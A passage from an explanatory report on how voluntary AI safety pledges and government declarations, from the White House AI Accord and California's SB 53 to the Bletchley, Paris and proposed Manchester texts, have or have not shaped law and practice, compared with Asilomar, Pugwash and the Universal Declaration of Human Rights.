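The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, they accepted that it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law, but said each company was committed to them regardless.

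The best part of this design is that the auditor reports to the board. A company can quietly ignore an auditor who reports only to the safety team, but directors who have received a written warning may later have to explain why they did nothing. The auditor's independence is less certain. Business Standard points out that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, and two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty.

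Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. AP also noted that the companies were already taking some of the measures in some form, or had promised them before. Measuring the Accord's effect will require knowing which measures each company already had in place on 28 September.

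The original text had no dates, but officials met the six companies on 3 December and announced some, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. (The report lists SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX.) The roadmap in the table's second row comes from Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), which quotes the White House statement more fully.

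| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Whether the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models | Whether the roadmap appears and contains dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | Little, unless the company publishes them |
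| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Little, unless the board discloses the meeting |

These dates have not yet passed, so nobody can judge whether the companies have complied. Even full compliance in January would be modest progress. Each company would have an auditor under contract by then, but the auditor need not have finished an audit. The companies are due to produce a plan for the technical controls by the end of December, but they set their own timeline for introducing the controls. The board committee has only to "aim" to meet, although directors can generally arrange a meeting within two months. None of the milestones requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

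### From pledge to law

Several governments have since turned parts of these pledges into legal duties, but the evidence that the pledges influenced these laws is stronger for some than for others.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the clearest case of a voluntary practice becoming law. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. In the law's findings, lawmakers noted that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, and gave as a reason to legislate that the developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public.

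That is good evidence that the frameworks shaped the law, but weaker evidence that the Seoul pledge did. By February 2024, three months before the summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks, and California's legislature was already considering compulsory safety protocols in a bill that Newsom later vetoed. The pledge probably helped by spreading the practice to companies such as Meta and Amazon, which made it harder for the industry to call the requirement unworkable.

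SB 53 also leaves out the boldest part of the Seoul pledge. It requires companies to follow their frameworks but does not forbid them to release a model that exceeds a particular level of risk. A company can even weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause exactly as it did.

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and called the framework's wording on this point ambiguous. Under the Seoul commitments the dispute would have ended there, but SB 53 lets the state attorney general take the company to court. Vague wording still protects a company, because a court can enforce only what the company wrote in its framework.

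New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is connected to the pledges less directly, through California's law. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a duty fairly close to the Seoul promise. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it, and the final law drops the ban and follows California's approach. Her office said the law built on California's framework.

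Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, which neither California's SB 53 nor the Seoul commitments do. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the Illinois audits among the state rules prompted by concern about more powerful models and recent cyber-attacks. It also compares the White House Accord's external auditors with new California laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors. California's legislature normally finishes passing bills by the end of August in even-numbered years, so it had almost certainly passed these laws before the Accord existed. The companies may have been promising audits that they could see legislators were about to require.

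The Seoul pledge cannot have caused the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, because negotiators had already agreed on those duties in December 2023. The EU's member states gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) made the pledge public.

The Act left its details to a code of practice and required the drafters to take international approaches into account, so the Seoul pledge could still influence them. Companies that sign the code, published in July 2025, commit to writing a safety framework, defining which risks are acceptable, and going ahead with a model only if its risks fall within those limits. This preserves, in substance, the Seoul promise not to deploy. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply to companies either way. Signing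 gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets them.

Stelling and colleagues observe that lawmakers increasingly treat the companies' frameworks as a way of holding the companies accountable, and write the frameworks into reporting requirements. This gives the original pledge more influence than its signatories may have expected. It also means the companies wrote much of the standard by which regulators will judge them.

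American federal policy has moved in the other direction. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that his administration described as building on the voluntary commitments companies had made that summer. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that he created a voluntary review of new models in June 2026.

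The practice of government testing nevertheless spread. In Wang and colleagues' study, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to give its AI Safety Institute access to their models. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let officials evaluate their models before release, in partnerships based on Biden-era agreements. Outsiders may find it difficult to check how this works in practice. Officials met the main AI companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, but the government did not publish the rulebook afterwards, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

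## What governments' declarations on AI have delivered

Governments have more ways than companies to act on a declaration about AI. They can pass a law, fund a laboratory, or put the subject on the agenda of the next summit. But ministers also like to announce at a summit what they have already decided at home, so a declaration may have had no influence on a new institute or law that follows it.

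### The OECD's principles and its definition of AI

The OECD's AI principles came from a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The text has five principles for everyone who builds or uses AI and five recommendations to governments, such as investing in research. Forty-two countries adopted it in May 2019, and 46 now adhere to it.

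A month later, the G20's ministers adopted the OECD's five principles. China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia had not adopted the OECD text, but they accepted the same wording through the G20. It is hard to point to a policy that any of them changed as a result. In 2020 the G20 published examples of national policies that advance the principles, but a government could submit a policy it had planned anyway.

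The OECD text had a clearer effect on European law, through its definition of an AI system. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI as software built with any of the techniques listed in an annex. The final Act instead follows the distinctive wording that the OECD adopted in November 2023, under which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The Act's preamble says that the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations. Few claims about a declaration's influence have evidence this good. However, the Act also influenced the OECD's definition, which the OECD revised while the EU was negotiating the Act and partly with the Act in mind.

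The definition matters because it determines which products the law covers. A bank's lending model that learned from past loans is covered, while a formula that an employee typed into a spreadsheet generally is not. But the definition doesn't oblige the bank to treat anyone fairly. Lawmakers borrowed the OECD's most technical sentence, but there is much less evidence that they needed its principles to conclude that AI should be fair or transparent.

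### UNESCO's Recommendation and its national assessments

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, appointed 24 experts in 2020 to draft a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It put their draft online and received tens of thousands of comments. Government representatives then negotiated the text, and all 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time, having left at the end of 2018.

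The Recommendation goes further than the OECD's text in places, for example by stating that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Nobody is going to enforce this ban, so governments can easily support it. China and Russia adopted the Recommendation with everyone else, and neither has since dismantled its networks of facial recognition cameras.

UNESCO followed its Recommendation with some practical work. Its Readiness Assessment Methodology is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, economy, education, infrastructure and culture, which local experts complete with the government before proposing next steps. This is probably most useful to a ministry with two people working on AI, which may not know which laws it lacks. By 2025 UNESCO counted more than 70 countries at some stage of the process, though it had published finished reports for far fewer. The count of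 70 measures uptake, since it includes countries that have only started. The number of proposals that governments later carried out would better indicate the Recommendation's effect.

### What followed the Bletchley summit

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI and to develop policies to reduce them, as BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety ‘Bletchley Declaration’* (2023) reported. The declaration mentions "relevant public sector capability" but does not create any institution.

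Britain had announced its institute for testing AI models before the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced one on the opening day. Both governments must therefore have made their decisions before the declaration appeared, although people often credit Bletchley with such institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and say Britain often helped to set them up. The summit may well have encouraged these later institutes, but a working British institute that could share its methods seems a more likely cause than the declaration's four words about the public sector.

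The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. It was still operating in May 2026, according to the British government announcement *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (DSIT, 2026), but its new name omits the word "safety". The British and American institutes had already dropped that word from their own names. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) treats the renaming as part of governments' wider shift in 2025 from safety to growth and competition. The American institute has since changed its name again, and its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British one's, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026).

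China agreed to the declaration but did not join the network. Its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, told the summit that China was willing to contribute to an international mechanism with global participation. At the time, Tech Monitor's *Governments agree Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at UK summit* called close cooperation between Washington and Beijing unlikely while the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

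The summit deserves more credit for the International AI Safety Report, in which a large group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio reviews the evidence on what AI can do and how it could cause harm. Governments backed the idea at Bletchley, and the scientists published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Britain announced the report in a statement separate from the declaration, so the report might have existed without the declaration, but probably not without the summit. The UN now has its own scientific panel, which released its first brief on 21 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

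The declaration also committed the countries to meet again, and they did, but each new host could change the agenda. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit produced no such thresholds.

### Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026

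At its AI Action Summit in February 2025, France gave as much attention to investment, jobs and the environment as to safety. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China and India, signed the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. The American government did not publish a detailed explanation, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI. Some critics suspected Britain of following Washington, which the British government's spokesman denied. If both governments meant what they said, France could not easily have won over both, because tougher and more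 specific wording on governance might have satisfied Britain but would have annoyed the Americans further.

The summit produced an initial $400 million from governments, charities and companies for Current AI, a foundation for AI projects in the public interest. The backers had arranged this funding before anyone signed the statement, so the foundation, like the British institute, was something a host had already decided to set up.

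India was much more successful at collecting signatures. In February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations initially endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The signatories included the United States, Britain and China. The declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and it relies on voluntary initiatives such as a charter on access to the technology and a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy. India had good reason to emphasise access, since many signatories have few advanced chips and no developer of frontier AI.

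The trade-off was that the declaration contains almost no commitments for the countries that do have frontier developers. It omits Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm and does not revive the thresholds from Seoul. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He could still endorse the declaration because nothing in it would have governed American companies.

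### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published firmer demands, accepting that the most powerful countries might stay away. Støre said the initiative responded to warnings from people at the AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

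The Call asks governments for mandatory testing and independent evaluation of companies' models. It also asks them to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

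Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that agency can send inspectors because states have signed agreements to admit them. The Call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and starts no testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Governments would have to negotiate these later.

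Finland's president published a list of 22 signatories on 21 September. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Reports differ on whether France supports the Call, but France is not on that list, which remained open to new names. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, are not on it either.

Matthias Spielkamp, the head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the endorsers chose the slowest option. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years, while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. His argument is particularly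 awkward for Ursula von der Leyen, one of the endorsers, because the Commission she leads enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. But Europe can regulate the models that companies sell there much more easily than those they train and use privately in California, so an international institution would still have a purpose even if Spielkamp got the enforcement he wants.

Britain's absence caused an argument at home. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, called the endorsers Britain's "natural allies". Jones accepted that Britain wanted to stay aligned with Washington, partly because Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has special access to American models, but he saw no reason for Britain not to sign. Burnham answered that Britain would use its G20 presidency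 to bring such initiatives together.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 people, most of whom joined by video, and some of them agreed to a declaration called the Paris Call. The declaration lists the Call for Control among the efforts that prepared the way for it. Unlike the Finnish and Norwegian text, its signatories include companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or China.

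The most useful promise is that developers will have mechanisms that can stop a model's operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". Most pledges about testing cover only the period before a model's release, whereas several of the 2026 incidents happened during training or internal tests. An evaluator could check this by asking a company to demonstrate a shutdown, although the text doesn't require a demonstration or give a date.

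The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that does not let outside evaluators in can therefore argue that this is its existing practice. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked force, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

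Governments also promised to offer confidential channels for employees to report serious risks without retaliation. Together with the companies, they agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They set no deadline for either, but outsiders will be able to see whether the repository exists.

It is already slightly unclear who signed what. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Canada's copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting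 and risk management, while the Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include verification. Verification is the term a reluctant company would most want to deny having agreed to, but the difference is small because all the signatories accept some independent evaluation elsewhere in the text.

Only five of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control appear on the Dutch list, although France may not have asked all the others. Britain declined to sign the Call but seven weeks later signed a text that endorses the Call's groundwork.

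| Text | United States | China | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control, list of 21 September 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, list of 10 November 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Of the five texts, only Bletchley and New Delhi have the support of both the United States and China, and neither requires a developer to do anything before releasing a model. Five texts are too few to prove that the two countries will agree only on texts without such requirements, and American policy also changed when Trump replaced Biden.

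### The proposed Manchester Compact

Burnham wants an agreement that includes both powers. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it leads the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four safeguards:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
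- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

The safeguards on incidents and independent checks could fairly easily be made specific enough to verify. "Quickly" could become a number of hours, as in the British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The safeguard on public confidence is too vague for anyone to breach.

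Human control is the most important of the four and the hardest to turn into a rule, because nobody knows how to guarantee it. Burnham's own advisers, the AI Security Institute directors de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), write in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The institute believes that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though it describes itself as highly uncertain. If the letter is right, no developer can currently show that it would be able to keep a promise to control a much more capable model.

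Elon Musk said at Bletchley in 2023 that the aim was a "third-party referee" that could sound the alarm about AI companies, and the letter comes fairly close to that. But its timing was political. Burnham asked the institute to set out its strongest concerns in time for his appearance before the committee, according to an unnamed source in a Politico analysis relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. The prime minister then cited the warning he had requested, though this is no reason to think that the institute exaggerated.

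The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, told Politico that officials usually settle the outline of an agreement at meetings in December or January and again in March. Leaders would then approve the Compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, the dates given in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham has told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, which undermines this timetable.

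The United States is the largest obstacle to agreement. G20 leaders work by consensus, and Trump told the UN in September that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt at global control of AI. Britain does not expect a separate session on AI at the Miami summit. Politico compares Burnham's plan with the 2009 London summit, where Gordon Brown won agreement on tighter financial regulation. But Brown was negotiating during a banking crisis that every government could see, with an American president who wanted a deal.

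According to the same analysis, British officials might get round this by starting with technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves, and leaving formal regulation until later. Many of these standards are already under discussion. This approach could get a text through the G20, but the text would resemble the White House Accord that Trump has already signed with American companies. To add to that accord, it would have to include China or have someone other than the companies check the results. Even the standards may take longer than the politicians want. Andrew Strait, who led work on societal resilience at the AI Security Institute until August, said that complete ones would take years.

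There is also disagreement in London. Burnham and his team worked on the four principles over the weekend before he presented them, according to someone familiar with the preparations. Tim Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said they needed much more work. A Labour MP complained that neither the Chinese nor the US government knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Allies of the prime minister deny that he simply needed something to announce.

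Britain's main asset is its institute's expertise, but the institute depends on the cooperation of companies that are mostly American. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. A developer that dislikes the Compact could therefore make it harder for Britain to do the testing the Compact calls for. According to Hughes, British officials have threatened to legislate if the companies are not open about new models. Passing such a law before Manchester would protect the institute's access better than relying on goodwill, but it could annoy the American government, whose agreement Burnham needs.

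### How researchers score summit promises

If the G20 adopts a Compact, researchers at the University of Toronto will probably assess it. Their G7 Research Group and G20 Research Group choose some of the promises from each summit and look for public evidence of what every member did before the next summit. Student volunteers do much of the work, and the groups invite comments on their drafts. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it promised.

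The groups then average the scores and convert the result to a percentage. Suppose the seven G7 countries and the EU promise to report serious AI incidents to one another, and five do so fully, two partly and one not at all. The average is +0.5, which converts to 75 per cent. If all eight had kept the promise only in part, the score would still be 50 per cent. Over the years, the G7 has averaged roughly 75 per cent and the G20 about 70 per cent.

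The groups have scored digital and AI promises in the same way. A high score may mean that governments kept their word, but it may also mean that they promised little. The G7's 2025 statement on AI, for example, included a competition to speed up government use of AI and a plan to help small businesses adopt it, as Shamir and Khullar describe. Most of these governments already wanted more AI in offices and factories, so they could expect a good score without restraining any developers.

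The groups' reports are most useful for finding promises that a government ignored or contradicted. To measure a declaration's effect, the researchers would also need a baseline. For the Manchester Compact, that would mean collecting G20 governments' plans now, before the text is written.

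## What scientists' and states' declarations achieved before AI

AI declarations are too recent for anyone to know their long-term effects, but scientists and governments published comparable texts decades ago, and historians have had time to study what followed. Some of these texts changed people's behaviour, though the change often took years and depended on who used the text afterwards.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

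In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked biologists everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. The committee worried, for example, that the experiments might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics that they do not resist in nature. Its chairman, Paul Berg of Stanford, had already shelved his own experiment with a virus that causes tumours in animals. All 11 signatories of the committee's letter were prominent scientists, and several would have to delay their own work. As far as anybody knows, laboratories kept to the pause until the following February.

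The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where the Future of Life Institute later chose its AI principles. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, count 155 invited participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 from the press. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day. In the final session, the participants debated it section by section and voted on amendments by a show of hands. The organisers rewrote it afterwards.

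Some participants, including the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, feared that their recommendations would become law. Alexander Capron recalled in a report by Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers in the room warned of a worse outcome, in which people who knew less about the field and cared less about its progress would step in because the scientists had not taken the lead in being careful.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment and matches them to types of experiment. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat or smoke in the laboratory. The next level banned sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth. Moderate-risk work required gloves and a laboratory with lower air pressure than the corridor, so that air would flow in. At the highest level, researchers had to pass through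 airlocks and shower before they left. For riskier experiments, they also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

A biologist could therefore look up the precautions for her own experiment. Copying random pieces of monkey DNA in bacteria required a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria, but a low-risk laboratory was generally enough for frog DNA. The participants agreed to postpone a few kinds of work, such as copying genes for toxins. They called all these categories provisional and proposed annual meetings to revise them.

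Compliance was voluntary until governments wrote their own codes. The conference never discussed a draft section on monitoring, so the organisers dropped it from the final statement and put a possible monitoring scheme in an appendix to their report. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines modelled on the Asilomar levels, and it could withdraw money from an institution that broke them. In 1977 it emerged that researchers in San Francisco had broken the guidelines by copying the rat insulin gene with materials that the NIH had not yet certified. They had destroyed the results and repeated the work with certified materials.

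The NIH loosened the rules as evidence accumulated. In 1979, for example, government scientists reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. By the early 1980s the NIH had exempted most experiments. Google and Anthropic decided for themselves when to relax their promises on AI, whereas biologists had to persuade the NIH, which funded them. However, the committee that advised the NIH included scientists from the field.

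Governments might have regulated this research without the conference. By February 1975 a British working party had published a report on the hazards and the NIH had appointed an advisory committee, both in response to the letter of July 1974. So the letter probably deserves most of the credit for starting the process, and the conference for the idea of matching containment to risk and for much of the detail.

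The circumstances were unusually favourable. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do these experiments, most of their leaders knew one another, and one agency funded much of the work in the United States. Commercial interest was only beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Genentech, the first company built on it, was founded in 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, so a similar agreement would have been much weaker if industry had already dominated the field. The scientists also gave up fairly little, since the pause lasted about seven months and the conference then allowed most of the research to go ahead.

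Critics mainly object to what the organisers left out. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by setting aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Biological weapons were a more urgent subject than most participants knew, because the Soviet Union, which had scientists at the meeting, was secretly building a large weapons programme. The meeting included a session on law and ethics, but almost nobody there represented the public, and ISAAA AfriCenter, which promotes biotechnology in Africa, notes that the continent was not represented. Ordinary people later proved able to judge the question. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to investigate. After several months the panel recommended letting the work continue with a few precautions beyond the NIH's.

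Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. This time they failed to produce a joint statement, according to *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025). GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, pointed out that the supporters included the drug company Amgen, although the organisers said that funders had no direct influence on the meeting's design. Thousands of laboratories and companies now use the technology, and no single funder could impose a common rule on them. The participants were also a larger and more varied group, who would have found it harder to agree in any case.

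### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London that Albert Einstein had approved shortly before he died. Its 11 signatories warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race and asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully. They also called on scientists to "assemble in conference", as Kraft and Sachse (2020) recount in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. Russell was firmly anti-communist, but one of his main collaborators, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a communist. This made it harder for either side in the Cold War to dismiss the statement as the other's propaganda.

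India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, offered to host the conference in Delhi in December 1956, but the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising forced the organisers to cancel, according to The Caravan's *Editor's Pick*. The businessman Cyrus Eaton then offered to pay for a meeting in Pugwash, his home town in Canada. Twenty-two scientists came in July 1957, four of them from the Soviet Union. The meeting had working groups on radiation, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, but Russell thought it mattered more that eminent people from both sides had met at all. The meetings became regular, and by 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one.

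Participants spoke privately and passed ideas on to officials at home. Communist governments chose their own participants, briefed them beforehand and questioned them afterwards. Soviet scientists were therefore less free to speak, but their government was more likely to hear what the Americans had said. Western scientists could criticise their governments openly, so officials often distrusted them. Over time, the Western participants came to include people with influence in government, such as Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser.

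Missile defence is some of the best evidence that these conversations mattered. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that if one side defended its cities against missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through. Many Soviet participants found this strange, because defending a city seemed obviously good. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, made the same objection to President Johnson in 1967. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences. The political scientist Bernd Kubbig, whose study Kraft and Sachse cite, calls the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers". Other scholars credit the conferences with ideas that influenced the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

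All three treaties had other causes too. Missile defences were expensive and worked badly. The test ban followed years of public anger about radioactive fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments. Outside Pugwash, Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, privately carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in the months before the test ban.

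Historians may never be able to separate these causes. People at Pugwash avoided writing down anything sensitive, and governments still keep many of the relevant files secret. Participants also wrote much of the early history. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, signed the manifesto and ran Pugwash for many years. RUSI's *Introducing the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in the Modern World* reports that he had no doubt the manifesto influenced public opinion about nuclear war. The Nobel committee awarded him and Pugwash its peace prize in 1995.

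The manifesto failed in its larger aim. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from fewer than 3,000 in 1955 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s. The most important sentence in the manifesto was probably the practical call for scientists to hold a conference, which then needed a wealthy man's funding to take place. The conferences plausibly helped governments negotiate arms limits once they wanted them, but there is little sign that the text itself led any government to seek limits.

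### The Universal Declaration in constitutions and in practice

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters consulted existing constitutions in 1947, later influenced new ones. *Getting to Rights* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Simmons, 2013) measured this influence with a database that records which of 74 rights each constitution contains. The declaration includes 35 of them, while constitutions in force in 1948 had 18 on average. The nine constitutions written in 1947 averaged 17.6 rights, and the six from 1949 averaged 31.

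Many things changed after the Second World War, so this jump alone proves little. Elkins and colleagues therefore compared rights the declaration includes with rights it omits. They counted how many of 350 later constitutions contained each right, and allowed for how common the right was in 1948 and how long it had existed. Rights in the declaration appeared about 53 per cent more often than comparable rights outside it.

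| Right | In the declaration? | Constitutions written 1915–1948 | Constitutions written 1949–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair trial | Yes | 5% | 33% |
| Presumption of innocence | Yes | 9% | 60% |
| Free development of one's personality | Yes | 1% | 22% |
| Petitioning the government | No | 73% | 47% |
| A lawyer for the accused | No | 20% | 64% |

The right to develop one's personality is especially good evidence that the declaration influenced national constitutions. No constitution in force in 1948 contained it, and many national drafters are unlikely to have thought of it independently. The right to a lawyer is evidence against this influence, because it spread widely even though the declaration omits it. Elkins and colleagues note that it spread faster after 1966, when a treaty included it.

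One weakness of the comparison is that, in the researchers' own data, the rights in the declaration were on average already spreading faster than the others before 1948. The drafters had picked many of them from recent constitutions, such as Haiti's of 1946 and Iceland's of 1944, so they may partly have chosen rights that were about to become popular anyway. The statistical model accounts for a right's age and popularity in 1948, but not directly for how fast it was spreading then. Some of the 53 per cent may therefore be due to the earlier trend.

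The declaration's principles also became binding law, but this took 28 years. In 1966 the UN adopted one treaty on civil and political rights and another on economic, social and cultural rights, and both took effect in 1976. Elkins and colleagues estimate that countries that ratified the first treaty later wrote constitutions that included about eight percentage points more of its rights than would otherwise be expected.

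The researchers tested whether governments then treated people better only for the treaty on civil and political rights. They used civil liberties ratings for 1972 to 2006 from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors democracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratifying the treaty went with a rating about 0.05 higher. A constitution with all the relevant civil liberties went with a rating about 0.12 higher than a constitution with none. These differences are modest, and a country that is becoming freer may ratify treaties, rewrite its constitution and stop jailing journalists in the same few years without any of these causing the others.

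Other studies have had less encouraging results. Oona Hathaway, a legal scholar, found in 2002 that countries that ratified human rights treaties sometimes had worse records than those that did not. A repressive government can sign to improve its reputation and change nothing. Later research by Beth Simmons, who co-wrote *Getting to Rights*, suggests that treaties improve practice mainly where people can organise politically or go to court to demand what their government has promised. This would explain why the declaration has changed what governments put in writing much more than how they treat prisoners.

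### The Helsinki Final Act

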